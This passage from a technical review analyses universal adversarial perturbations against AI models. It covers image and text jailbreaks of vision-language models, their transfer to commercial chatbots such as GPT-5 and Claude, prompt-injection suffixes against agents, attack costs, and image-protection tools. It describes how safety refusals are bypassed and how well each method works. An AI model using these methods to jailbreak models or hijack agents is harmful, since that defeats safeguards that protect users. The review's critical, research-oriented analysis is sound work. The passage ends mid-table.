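TarVRoM makes two further changes. One of the target views always shows the region the surrogate encoder attends to most, which gives the search a steady reference. The search also gives more weight to matching the parts of a photograph that already resemble something in the target. Together with the averaging, these changes raised success on new photographs from 38.0% to 52.0% on GPT-4o, but only from 8.7% to 10.0% on Claude, where the weighting slightly reduced success.

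### More training photographs

The number of photographs in the search had a larger effect than any of these changes. The table shows how TarVRoM's success rate depended on it.

| Photographs in the search | GPT-4o: own | GPT-4o: new | Claude: own | Claude: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.0% | 9.0% | 15.0% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 98.0% | 27.0% | 28.0% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 87.0% | 42.3% | 23.0% | 12.8% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 61.7% | 25.0% | 15.0% |

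A pattern made from two photographs overfits them and behaves much like a per-image perturbation. With 20 photographs, the gap on GPT-4o between the photographs used to make the pattern and new ones shrinks from 86 percentage points to 24.

On GPT-4o, the last doubling, from 10 to 20 photographs, still raised success on new photographs by 19 points, so 61.7% is probably not the most this method can reach. On Claude, the same doubling added about two points.

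The decline on the attack's own photographs is less certain than the rise on new ones. All the percentages for its own photographs fit a test with ten target images better than one with 100. If the test used only ten targets, 95.0% is 19 successes in 20 trials, which is too few trials to show a real difference from 85.5%. The paper also reports slightly different results for Claude on new photographs, 15.0% here and 15.9% in the main comparison.

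### A learned starting point

TarVRoM still needs a separate pattern for each target image. Lu and colleagues reduced the work needed for each new target by learning a good starting pattern in advance.

They began with a blank pattern $\delta_0$ and ran a few rounds of the search for each of several randomly chosen targets. They then moved the starting pattern a small way towards the average $\bar\delta$ of the results, cut it back to the budget, and repeated the procedure with other targets:

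$$\delta_0\leftarrow\Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta_0+\eta(\bar\delta-\delta_0)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the move and $\Pi_\epsilon$ enforces the budget. The starting pattern should lie close to good patterns for many targets, so that a short search can reach any of them. It is not meant to produce any particular description itself.

| Rounds of search for the target | From a blank pattern | From the learned pattern |
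|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25.0% | 54.7% |
| 100 | 42.3% | 56.3% |
| 200 | 48.0% | 59.7% |
| 300 | 52.0% | 61.7% |

On new photographs with GPT-4o, 50 rounds starting from the learned pattern had a slightly higher success rate than 300 rounds starting from a blank one. On Gemini, both success rates were 49.0%.

By the paper's figures, the preparation takes 10,000 rounds, about as many as 33 complete searches of 300 rounds each. Each new target then needs 250 fewer rounds for about the same success, so the preparation reduces the total number of rounds only if the attacker has more than 40 targets.

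How much computation the universal attack saves over per-image attacks depends on how many photographs the attacker has for each target. Each round of the search updates the pattern once for every pairing of a training photograph with a view of the target, so 20 photographs and four views require 80 updates. A search of 300 rounds thus takes as many updates as 80 per-image searches of 300 steps each. Using the break-even formula given earlier and FOA-Attack's 93.0% success rate, the universal attack from a blank pattern takes less computation per success once the attacker has more than about 143 photographs for the same target. With 50 rounds from the learned pattern, this threshold drops to about 23, not counting the preparation. The comparison is rough because the work per update differs somewhat between the two methods.

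The benefit for an entirely new target may be smaller than in the table. In the published pseudocode, the practice targets come from the same pool as the targets for the final attack. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the starting pattern had already adapted to some of the test targets.

### Newer models

Zhao and colleagues tested per-image attacks on commercial models much newer than GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. FOA-Attack succeeded on 44% of 100 image pairs with GPT-6 Astra, less than half its rate on GPT-4o. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 it succeeded on 87%, almost five times its rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two studies used different image pairs and judge models, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large.

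The paper's own per-image attack, which averages gradients over crops, reached a success rate of 60% on GPT-6 Astra and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. It did better with 100 steps than M-Attack did with 500, but each step uses ten crops, so the 100 steps require about twice as many passes through the surrogate encoders. On the GPT-6 models it also needed a fairly large perturbation budget, since no attack in the comparison succeeded on more than 20% of pairs at 4/255.

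Zhao and colleagues did not test universal patterns, so their results don't show how much of its success such a pattern would keep on new photographs. They do show that success rates on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 poorly predict those on later models from the same companies. Rates are also hard to compare between papers, because the way researchers set up a competing method can evidently matter as much as which model they attack. AnyAttack succeeded on 28% of pairs with GPT-6 Astra in this study but on only about 6% with GPT-4o in the earlier one, although the other attacks succeeded much more often on GPT-4o.

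### When the attacker controls only some of the images

Many models can now take several images at once, for example when an assistant reads a web page. An attacker might place an advertisement on the page or post a picture in the comments, but can't know how many other images the model will receive or in what order. *LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) presents a universal attack designed for this situation. The researchers computed two patterns on one open model, using 17,000 training examples, and added them to two of the images in each test question.

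The search favors patterns that draw the model's attention from the clean images and text to the perturbed images, so that two perturbed images can affect the whole answer. Ishmam and colleagues call this a "contagious" effect. The search also weakens the link between each perturbed image and its label, such as "image 1", so that the attack depends less on the order of the images. The attack still worked best when the perturbed images came first. Adding a second pattern raised the success rate considerably, but further patterns added little.

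Across seven open models and five collections of questions, the models answered incorrectly in 75.8% of cases under the attack, compared with an average of 56.3% for the strongest earlier attacks. The attack uses the same patterns across photographs, questions and models, but the attacker cannot choose the answer. Any wrong answer counts as a success, which is a much easier goal than TarVRoM's.

The error rates also include questions that the models would have got wrong without an attack. NLVR2, one of the collections, consists of true-or-false questions about pairs of photographs, so random guessing would be wrong half the time. Under attack, the model used in the search got 52.7% of the NLVR2 questions wrong, barely more than guessing would give. Most of the other models had higher overall error rates. A perturbation rarely works better on models it was not made for, so some of those models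 were probably weaker at the questions to begin with.

The lead over earlier attacks is uncertain too, because two of the competing methods have identical scores on all five collections for the model used in the search. The evidence for the contagious effect is inconsistent. Removing the part of the objective that targets this effect lowers the success rate on one collection by about 3 percentage points in one comparison and about 12 in another.

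Computing the universal patterns took about 48 GPU-hours, and adding them to a new example took half a second. A method that optimises each image separately took 600 seconds per example. If the hardware was the same, the universal attack takes less total time after about 290 examples. However, the per-image method aims at jailbreaks, so the two do not produce the same result.

### Perturbing the image and the text together

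An attacker who controls both the image and the question can reuse one perturbation of each across many inputs. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (Fang, Fang and Wang) optimised one image pattern and one text perturbation to make a model give the same chosen reply, such as "I am sorry", to any picture and question. The image pattern repeats a small patch of texture across the picture, and the objective includes a term meant to make the two perturbations reinforce each other.

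Each reply's score measures its similarity in meaning to the chosen reply. The table gives the average scores for the open model LLaVA on a set of generated pictures.

| Perturbation | Average similarity to the chosen reply |
|---|---|
| None | 0.424 |
| Text only | 0.681 |
| Image only | 0.693 |
| Both, optimised separately | 0.793 |
| Both, optimised together | 0.872 |

Ordinary replies already score 0.424, so a score of 0.872 is not an 87% success rate. Measured from that baseline, the image pattern and the text perturbation each achieved about 60% of the joint attack's effect when used alone. On general questions about a picture, the image pattern alone did not help, scoring 0.438 compared with 0.472 for unaltered inputs. A joint attack thus loses much of its strength when the attacker controls only the picture, as is usual for someone who posts images for others to find.

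Fang and colleagues describe their attack as needing only queries to the model, but they add the text perturbation to the internal vectors that represent the prompt, which users of a commercial chatbot cannot change directly. They report success rates of 38% to 50% on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, but an outsider would first have to convert the text perturbation into words, which would probably make it less effective.

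These numbers deserve little weight. In most rows of the main comparison, the new attack beats the next best by exactly 0.050 on every task, and the next best beats the third by exactly 0.030. Separate measurements would almost never differ so regularly. The paper also gives two different perturbation budgets, and puts the running time at six minutes in one place and an average of 12 hours in another. Sharing a perturbation across both kinds of input is plausible, but this experiment does not establish how well it works.

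### Inputs that arrive too quickly

Some systems receive new images too quickly for an attacker to run a separate search on each one. A robot controller, for example, receives a new camera frame many times a second, and each frame differs from the last as the robot moves. By the earlier estimates, one PGD step on a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters takes between 0.07 and 0.27 seconds on an A100. At ten frames a second, the attacker has time for at most one step before the next frame arrives. A search of 500 steps would take between 36 seconds and a little over two minutes, and the robot would receive hundreds more frames in that time.

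An attack that computes gradients only through a small vision encoder would be faster. With a 300-million-parameter encoder, the attacker could take roughly 9 to 23 steps between frames, and could start each search from the previous frame's perturbation because consecutive frames often look similar. The attacker would still need to read the camera feed and alter it as it arrives, and an attacker with that much control might have simpler ways to interfere with the robot.

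A printed patch requires no such access. The attacker computes it beforehand and places it where the camera will see it, as in the robot experiment in *DRIFT*. The patch has to be universal, because it must work unchanged on every frame while its apparent size, angle and lighting change as the robot moves. It cannot be tuned to each frame, but the attacker can compensate by making it as conspicuous as the setting allows, since a visible object does not have to stay within a limit of a few colour levels per pixel.

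Live speech presents a similar problem. The attacker doesn't know what a person will say until they have said it, and cannot alter sound that the speech model has already received. The attacker can therefore search for a separate perturbation for each sentence only in recordings. For live speech, the attacker has to optimise a short sound segment on many recordings beforehand and play it before or during whatever the person says. The segment has to work with different voices and sentences and, if played through a loudspeaker, despite echoes and background noise.

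## Transfer to models the attacker cannot inspect

A universal perturbation computed on a surrogate is useful against a commercial model only if it transfers. Perturbations that change a model's description of a photograph can transfer, as TarVRoM's did to GPT-4o. Results for jailbreak images conflict. A large 2024 study found almost no transfer, but two attacks published in 2026 reportedly transfer fairly well.

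### Forty models and almost no transfer

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine et al., 2024) tested whether attacks transfer among more than 40 open models. Most came from Prismatic, a collection of models that share training code but combine different vision encoders, language models and training data. The researchers built 18 more in the same way. This let them check whether an attack transfers between models that share a particular component.

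Each image had to work for many harmful requests, so the researchers used the universal objective and summed the loss over both the requests and the attacked models. An image optimized against a single model always jailbroke that model within 500 gradient steps, whether or not its language model had received safety training. The image had no effect on other models, even those that shared the attacked model's vision encoder or language model.

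Schaeffer and colleagues then attacked three groups of eight models. A single image broke all eight models in a group, on requests that the search had not used. Finding it took about as many steps as finding an image for one model, but each step took about eight times as much computation. The images did not transfer to any model outside their group, even after much longer searches.

The researchers suspect that optimizing over pixels gives the search too much freedom, because pixels allow vastly more possible inputs than a short suffix does. The search can find an image that works against eight models without exploiting anything they share with a ninth.

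Attacks did transfer between near-identical models. Four models started from the same vision encoder, language model and initial weights in the projection network connecting the two. One was trained on a single dataset, and the other three on that dataset plus additional data. An image optimised on the first model raised the harmfulness scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first.

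These percentages are rescaled average ratings, not attack success rates. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model, rated how harmful and useful each answer was on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the ratings to percentages. A score of 87.5% means an average rating of 4.5, and 40% to 60% means 2.6 to 3.4. A middling average could come from half-useful answers or from a mixture of full answers and refusals.

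An adversarial image made for one model had no effect on a second model that had identical starting components but was trained slightly differently. In the attacked model, the projection network and the language model were trained together from the start. In the second model, the projection network was first trained alone. This suggests that transfer depends heavily on how the projection network passes visual information to the language model.

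In the last experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues optimised images on eight models closely related to a victim model. These images worked on most victims nearly as well as any image could, but again not on the model whose projection network was first trained on its own. The researchers have no precise definition of "highly similar", so an attacker cannot easily tell in advance whether a set of surrogates is similar enough.

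### How long a perturbation lasts

The same study gives some idea of how long a perturbation keeps working as a model is trained further. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised an image on a model that had gone through its training data once, then tried it on later versions of that model. The effect faded as training continued. After three passes through the data, the harmfulness score was about 40% with the attack and about 30% without it.

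If the first version also scored about 30% without an attack, the image's effect shrank from 57 percentage points to 10. The remaining 10 points are uncertain, because the researchers saw success rates vary by about that much from random sampling alone. Between the two versions, the model had only been trained further on the same data.

Some model updates reduce the transfer of attacks less than others. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets, producing 13 closely related versions. They attacked these with soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors that the attacker feeds to the model in place of token embeddings. Many soft prompts worked as well on the other versions as on the one they were made for. The versions' representations of the same text were almost identical, with an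 average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

How long a perturbation keeps working depends on how much an update changes the model's internal representations, which an outsider cannot observe. An adversarial image might still work after several light updates, then stop working when the company retrains one small component.

Replacing a failed image takes little compute if the target model is open. At the earlier estimate of 17 to 25 trillion FLOPs per image step, 500 steps with eight requests each take 7 to $10\times10^{16}$ FLOPs, which is about as much as one GCG search, or 5 to 18 minutes on an A100. If the model is closed, the attacker has to find a suitable surrogate again, and a new search on the old surrogate may produce an image that fails for the same reason as the last one.

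A universal search has to break even with separate searches before an update disables the perturbation, because the update also ends the savings from reusing it. In the earlier example, the attacker would have to use each suffix on at least 57 prompts before an update disabled it.

### Why images might transfer worse than text

Gupta and colleagues propose that an attack can transfer if it changes the input that two models share, but usually not if it changes a model's internal representation. They illustrate this with two networks that compute the same function. The first turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ and computes its output as $w\cdot\phi(x)$. The second uses a rotated version of this representation and compensates for the rotation when it computes the output.

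A change to $x$ has the same effect on both networks. But if the attacker adds a vector $\delta$ to the representation, the output changes by $w\cdot\delta$ in the first network and by $w\cdot Q\delta$ in the second, where $Q$ is the rotation. For the strongest $\delta$ of a given length, the ratio between the two effects is

$$R=\frac{w\cdot Qw}{\|w\|^2},\qquad \mathbb{E}|R|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

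where $H$ is the number of values in the representation and the estimate assumes a random rotation. With $H=4{,}096$, a common size in language models with 7 billion parameters, the attack keeps about 1.2% of its effect on average, and it is as likely to push the second network in the wrong direction as in the right one.

In this account, text is the real input of a vision-language model, because the language model learned from text. A projection network, which each developer trains separately, converts images into vectors, so a jailbreak image acts more like a change to the model's internal representation than like a text prompt.

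Two experiments support the idea. In the first, the researchers optimised GCG suffixes on pairs of Prismatic models and tested them on 14 others without any image. Success ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the victim, and tended to be higher when the victim's language model came from the same family. In the second, they skipped the projection network and optimised the vectors it normally passes to the language model. These attacks transferred, which suggests the projection network is the main obstacle.

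The rotation is an extreme case, because models trained on similar data may represent images more alike than chance would predict. The researchers also tested only models with a separate vision encoder, while some newer models process images and text together from the start. TarVRoM's results show that some image attacks do transfer, so the theory cannot rule out transfer entirely. TarVRoM imitates features that many vision encoders recognise, so it probably needs less control over the language model than a jailbreak does.

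### Simpler patterns and a looser target

UltraBreak, which Cui and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, restricts the search so that it cannot rely on details peculiar to one surrogate. The attack repeatedly moves, rotates and resizes the image during the search and penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which eliminates fine noise. The resulting images contain smooth shapes that resemble letters, and the researchers suggest that many models respond to these shapes because they have learned to read text in images.

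These restrictions make the search harder, because small changes to the picture can change the loss abruptly. Cui and colleagues therefore also loosened the target. A standard search counts only an exact sequence of words as success, whereas UltraBreak also gives credit for words with a similar meaning. Each step takes 17% longer than in a standard search. At the reported speed, one search takes about 2.7 hours on an H100, a newer Nvidia GPU than the A100.

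The researchers optimised an image on one surrogate, Qwen2-VL-7B, and tested it on five other open models. Without an attack, these models complied with 41% of the requests in the SafeBench collection and 6% of those in AdvBench, an older collection that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. The image raised these rates to 71% and 52%, gains of 30 and 46 percentage points. On MM-SafetyBench, a third collection, it raised the rate from 35% to 58%, a gain of 23 points.

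These results are not due to the image alone, because the attack also adds instructions to the written request. Cui and colleagues tested the added wording without the image on four of the five victim models. The table shows attack success rates.

| Victim model | SafeBench: no attack | SafeBench: wording only | SafeBench: wording and image | AdvBench: no attack | AdvBench: wording only | AdvBench: wording and image |
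|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 22.9% | 51.1% | 72.7% | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.3% | 12.4% | 60.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 80.3% | 92.1% | 88.3% | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 46.0% | 7.6% | 66.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| Average | 40.9% | 40.8% | 71.8% | 6.3% | 26.0% | 57.6% |

On SafeBench, the wording made no difference on average and the image added 31 points. On AdvBench, the wording added about 20 points and the image another 32. (The paper gives 25.5% as the AdvBench average for wording alone, but its rates for the four models average 26.0%.)

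The results behind the averages differ widely between models. On LLaVA-1.6, the wording alone was enough for almost every request, and adding the image slightly lowered the SafeBench rate. On GLM-4.1V, the wording made the model refuse far more SafeBench requests than before. Adding the image then raised the rate by 58 points, but only 20 of those were a gain over the plain request. Qwen2.5-VL provides the clearest evidence that the image has an effect, because the wording did almost nothing on either collection. That model is a later relative of the surrogate, although its developers trained it separately.

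A comparison with no image leaves open the possibility that any image would weaken a model's refusals. Another of the paper's tests partly addresses this. An image optimised without the restrictions broke the surrogate on 90% of SafeBench requests, compared with 82% for the full method. On the other models, its success rate on AdvBench was only 30%, 4 points higher than with the wording alone. An ordinary search produced an image that worked on its surrogate but had little effect on other models, much as in the 2024 study.

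UltraBreak gained less on commercial models. On three small ones, GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, it succeeded on 32% of requests on average, compared with 20% without an attack. The percentages suggest a test of about 50 requests, so the gain on each model would be five to seven requests. The researchers left out the most harmful requests, partly so that the providers would not block them. They did not test the wording separately on these models, so some of the 12-point gain may come from the wording rather than the image.

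The gain disappeared on larger models. The success rate on GPT-5 was 26% with the attack and 24% without it, and on Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 20% with the attack and 30% without it. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the size difference between the surrogate and the victims. In their experiments with open Qwen models, transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate and weakened with a larger victim. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also differ from the surrogate in safety training and design, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of size.

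### A path of jailbreak images

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, take a different approach, in which they search for a continuous path of working images instead of a single one. They first use PGD to find two jailbreak images, $v_1$ and $v_2$, for the same request. They then connect them with a curve,

$$v(u)=(1-u)^2v_1+2u(1-u)\,v_c+u^2v_2,\qquad 0\le u\le1$$

and adjust the image $v_c$, which sets the curve's shape, until images along the whole curve have a low loss.

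On the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, all 21 images sampled from one such curve worked. On a straight line between the same two endpoints, 12 of 21 worked, with most failures near the middle. The loss reached 5.26 near the midpoint of the line but never exceeded 0.0001 on the curve. This shows that two separate solutions can belong to one connected region, at least for this pair of images. An attacker who has computed one curve can draw as many different images from it as needed, so blocking copies of a known jailbreak image would not stop the others.

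Images that work on the surrogate may fail on other models, so the attack also uses two small predictors for each victim model. One estimates how likely the victim is to answer rather than refuse, given an image, and the other estimates how likely the answer is to be harmful. The search favours parts of the image space where both estimates are high.

To train the predictors, the attacker needs labels from the victim itself, each of which requires querying the model and judging its reply. At the earlier price of a third of a cent per query, the queries for 10,000 labels would cost only about $33 per victim model. But thousands of harmful queries give the provider a chance to notice the attack, and a model update may make the labels out of date. The method therefore requires more access than UltraBreak, which needs no replies from the victim before the final attempt.

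The labels may also add little to the success rate. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the surrogate, the attack succeeded on 70% of requests to InternVL3.5-8B and 79% to Gemma-3-12B. The predictors matter within this method, since removing either one lowered the rates to between 39% and 56%. But FORCE, an earlier method that uses a different kind of search and reduces the attack's dependence on features specific to the surrogate, reached 66% and 75% on the same two models.

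Zhang and colleagues compared their attack on commercial models with FigStep, which writes the harmful request into a picture as text. They report that their attack succeeded on average 42% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 47% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 17% and 20% for FigStep. They give no success rate for plain requests on these two models, so it is unclear how much either method adds. These attacks used images made for individual requests. They tested a universal image only on open models, where it worked for 34 of 40 new requests on the surrogate and 22 of 40 on InternVL3.5-8B.

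The results on commercial models fit together more exactly than separate measurements should. When the two attacks' success rates on GPT-5.6 are plotted against each other, 12 of the 13 harm categories lie within 0.02 percentage points of a single straight line. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of the 13 lie on another line. The reported standard deviation between runs is about 2 to 6 points, so real measurements would scatter around any such line. The fluency scores for replies to plain requests and to the weaker attacks on open models follow the success rates just as exactly. The reported gains deserve little weight until another group repeats the experiments.

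### What could explain the conflict

The three studies measured different things, as the table shows.

| | Schaeffer and colleagues | Cui and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image reused for many requests | Yes | Yes | Only in one test on open models |
| Models used in the search | One to eight | One | One, plus predictors trained on each victim's replies |
| Victim models | Open models, mostly from one collection | Newer open models and five commercial ones | Open and commercial models from 2025 and 2026 |
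| Judge | Claude 3 Opus, with a graded rating | A classifier from HarmBench, yes or no | GPT-6, yes or no |
| Comparison | The same model with the unoptimised starting image | The request without an attack | Plain requests on open models, FigStep on commercial ones |

The difference in search method is the best-supported explanation for the conflict between the 2024 study and UltraBreak. When Cui and colleagues removed their restrictions on the image, most of the transfer disappeared, even though the victim models, requests and judge stayed the same. Schaeffer and colleagues had not claimed that transferable images were impossible, and wrote that they lacked the resources to try more sophisticated attacks.

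Differences between judges probably explain less. Schaeffer and colleagues rejected the HarmBench classifier because it often disagreed with their own reading of the answers, and Cui and colleagues used a classifier of the same name. A judge that is too lenient raises the success rate both with and without the attack, and subtracting one rate from the other removes the error only if it is the same size in both. Cui and colleagues also used StrongREJECT, which scores how specific and convincing an answer is on a scale from 0 to 1. The average AdvBench score for the four models in the earlier table rose from 0.06 without an attack to 0.45 with one. The added wording accounts for part of this increase, but it would be hard to attribute the rest to one faulty classifier.

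Without a baseline, an attack can appear to transfer when it does not. Schaeffer and colleagues examined an earlier claim by Niu and colleagues, who had counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, including nonsense, and had not reported how often the models complied without the attack. One example Niu and colleagues published was LLaVA's answer to a request accompanied by a jailbreak image. LLaVA wrote almost the same answer when Schaeffer and colleagues gave it the request with no image.

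Even the baseline compliance rates vary widely between studies. On MM-SafetyBench, Cui and colleagues found that their five victim models complied with between 21% and 44% of requests without an attack. Zhang and colleagues, who combined MM-SafetyBench with AdvBench, reported between 5% and 6% for their three open models. The studies used different models, judges and mixtures of requests. Given these baselines, a success rate of 50% would mean a gain of perhaps 15 points in the first study and 45 in the second.

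The choice of victim models may also matter. If UltraBreak's letter-like shapes work because models have learned to read text in images, they should work better on recent models, which have had more of this training than many of those in the 2024 study. Researchers could separate this effect from that of the search method by running UltraBreak on the 2024 models and comparing its image with an ordinary picture, keeping the written request the same. None of the three studies did this.

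UltraBreak brought no clear gain on large commercial models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is consistent with the 2024 study. Only the results of Zhang and colleagues suggest otherwise, and their attack ran a separate search for each request and used feedback from the victim model.

### The dispute over text suffixes

The contrast between images and text assumes that text suffixes transfer, which researchers also dispute. Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that suffixes optimised on open models also worked on commercial chatbots. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer among 13 open models and found it inconsistent. They later gave the paper a more cautious title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*.

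Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, consider transfer well established and ask when it happens. They ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests for each of four open models, producing 10,000 suffixes per model. Like Ben-Tov and colleagues, they found that the suffixes differed widely in universality. Some failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

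To explain the differences, the researchers used the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average internal activation on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. Let $r$ be this direction, $a(x)$ the activation for a request and $a(x\oplus s)$ the activation after the attacker adds suffix $s$. The suffix's push away from refusal is

$$\text{push}(x,s)=a(x)\cdot r-a(x\oplus s)\cdot r$$

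Suffixes transferred more often when they shifted the model's activations more, and requests that activated the refusal direction less were easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between two requests mattered much less. Across nearly a million combinations per model, it explained at most 5% of the variation in whether a suffix made for one request worked on the other.

Transfer between models was also asymmetric, with suffixes from Llama-3.2-1B working better on Qwen2.5-3B than suffixes from Qwen did on Llama. This could reflect how vulnerable each victim was, since Qwen was the easiest of the four models to break with its own suffixes and Llama-3.2 the hardest. The asymmetry therefore does not establish that a model that is hard to break makes a better surrogate.

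The findings of Meade and colleagues and of Ball and colleagues are compatible. Some suffixes transfer to some other models, but an attacker cannot count on a particular suffix working on a particular model.

Newer measurements suggest that transfer depends heavily on how the surrogate and victim models are related. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes suffixes optimised on the open model Qwen3-4B for prompt injection against AI agents. The test used 20 pairs of tasks for which the attack had already succeeded at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B. The table compares suffixes made for a single task with universal ones.

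| Model | Single-task suffixes | Universal suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (surrogate) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

On the larger Qwen model, the universal suffixes kept about three-quarters of their success rate, and the single-task suffixes kept two-fifths. The universal suffixes succeeded less often than the single-task ones on the surrogate but more often on both Qwen3-32B and Gemini. Suffixes that have to work for several tasks may depend less on the details of one model, though a test with 20 pairs of tasks is too small to settle this. Transfer can also be low within a model family. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured a rate of 15% between two Qwen models in their jailbreak tests.

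At a transfer rate of 1.9%, an attacker would need about 53 single-task searches for each success on Gemini 2.5 Flash, even if every suffix had first worked on the surrogate. A universal suffix with a 7.7% rate would succeed on about one task in 13, and the attacker would need only the initial search.

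## Perturbations that protect images from generative models

Salman and colleagues consider it impossible to prevent malicious image editing altogether, so they aim to make it take more effort. But protecting images with adversarial perturbations also takes effort from the owner, and an artist or photographer may have thousands of pictures to treat before publishing them.

Protection tools try to prevent two uses of pictures. In editing, someone gives a model one picture and a written instruction. In personalisation, someone fine-tunes a model on a few pictures of a person or by an artist, usually by training a small add-on called a LoRA, to generate new pictures of that person or in that artist's style. Personalisation is harder to prevent because the perturbation has to keep working while the model's weights change.

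### Misleading the encoder or the whole process

The cheaper approach misleads only the encoder $E$, by moving the latent of picture $x$ towards that of another image $y$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|E(x+\delta)-E(y)\|_2^2$$

PhotoGuard (Salman and colleagues) can use a plain grey image as $y$. Glaze uses the artist's work redrawn in a different style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) report in *Glaze* that a model trained on the altered works learns the wrong style, so its imitations look recognisably different from the artist's work.

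PhotoGuard's other method targets the final edited picture:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|f(x+\delta)-y\|_2^2$$

Here $f$ is the complete editing process, including the encoder, every denoising step and the decoder. Computing a gradient requires working backwards through all of these steps using the intermediate results of each one, so time and memory grow with the number of denoising steps. *MIRAGE* (2026) gives these time and memory requirements as the reason later work concentrated on the encoder.

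Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, measured the time and memory that the two methods needed on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator from 2022. With 100 iterations each, the encoder method took 8 seconds and 6.5 gigabytes of GPU memory per picture, and the full method took 212 seconds and 30.8 gigabytes. Without a GPU, the encoder method took about 5 minutes and the full method about 45.

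Tools against personalisation often increase the model's error in predicting noise, the same error that fine-tuning tries to reduce. They do this at one randomly chosen denoising step at a time, so they don't have to backpropagate through the whole process. According to *DCT-Shield* (2025), Mist combines this objective with an attack on the encoder. Anti-DreamBooth also fine-tunes a copy of the model while searching for the perturbation, to anticipate what an imitator would do, but this makes it much slower.

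### The cost of protecting a collection

Ahn, Yoo and colleagues (2024) timed several early tools and their own, FastProtect, in *Nearly Zero-Cost Protection Against Mimicry by Personalized Diffusion Models* (presented at the CVPR conference in 2025). The table shows the time to protect one 512 by 512 pixel picture and the results for paintings. DISTS measures the visible difference between the protected picture and the original. FID measures how far the fine-tuned model's output is from real pictures, so a higher value means better protection.

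| Tool | Laptop processor | A100 GPU | Visibility (DISTS, lower is better) | Protection (FID, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard (2023) | 370 s | 7 s | 0.107 | 350.9 |
| Mist (2023) | 1,440 s | 40 s | 0.129 | 357.0 |
| Anti-DreamBooth (2023) | 7,278 s | 225 s | 0.114 | 347.7 |
| FastProtect | 2.9 s | 0.04 s | 0.110 | 356.1 |

The researchers adjusted the strength of each tool to give similar protection, so the tools differ mainly in speed and visibility. At these speeds, protecting 1,000 pictures on the laptop would take PhotoGuard more than four days, Mist almost 17 days, Anti-DreamBooth 12 weeks and FastProtect 48 minutes. The speeds of the 2023 tools are now mainly of historical interest, but they explain why few people could protect a large collection at home.

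Glaze is absent from the comparison. Its developers distribute the program for free but keep the code private to make attacks harder to design. After releasing it in March 2023, they learned that many artists worked on mobile devices and that few had a powerful GPU. That August, they launched WebGlaze, an invitation-only service that processes artists' pictures on rented GPU servers. Artists don't pay for the computation, but research grants still have to pay for it with every picture.

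### Precomputed patterns

A universal perturbation would reduce the work for each new picture to adding one shared pattern, but Ahn and colleagues found that it protected less well than a separate search for each picture. At almost identical visibility, FID fell from 227.6 with separate searches to 207.6 with the shared pattern.

FastProtect recovers most of this loss with a small set of patterns. It sorts images into four groups by their latents, then adds one pattern made for the image's group and another shared by all four. This raised FID to 225.9, closing about nine-tenths of the gap. Averaging the four group patterns instead of choosing the matching one raised FID only to 214.5. This suggests that the universal pattern fell short mainly because it ignored each image's content, and less because a single pattern can hold too little information.

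The training also used signals from inside the encoder, and the tool chose among three sets of patterns according to the picture's texture. These two changes raised FID to 238.8, above the result for separate searches with PhotoGuard. FastProtect also weakens the pattern where a viewer would notice it most, such as in a clear sky.

Lee and colleagues returned to a single pattern, designed to prevent editing. It makes the model treat any picture as if it showed a chosen subject, such as a tiger. Diffusion models use cross-attention to relate parts of a picture to words in the prompt. The researchers search for a pattern that makes the model's cross-attention response to the word "tiger" resemble its response for a real tiger picture. The pattern also moves the response to the picture's true description away from what it was for the unperturbed picture.

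The table compares this pattern with other methods on 500 generated pictures. LPIPS measures visible difference. The first column compares the protected and unprotected versions of each picture after editing, and the second compares them before editing.

| Method | Change in the edit (LPIPS, higher is better) | Visibility (LPIPS, lower is better) | GPU time per picture | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
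| PhotoGuard, encoder | 0.584 | 0.471 | 8 s | 6.5 GB |
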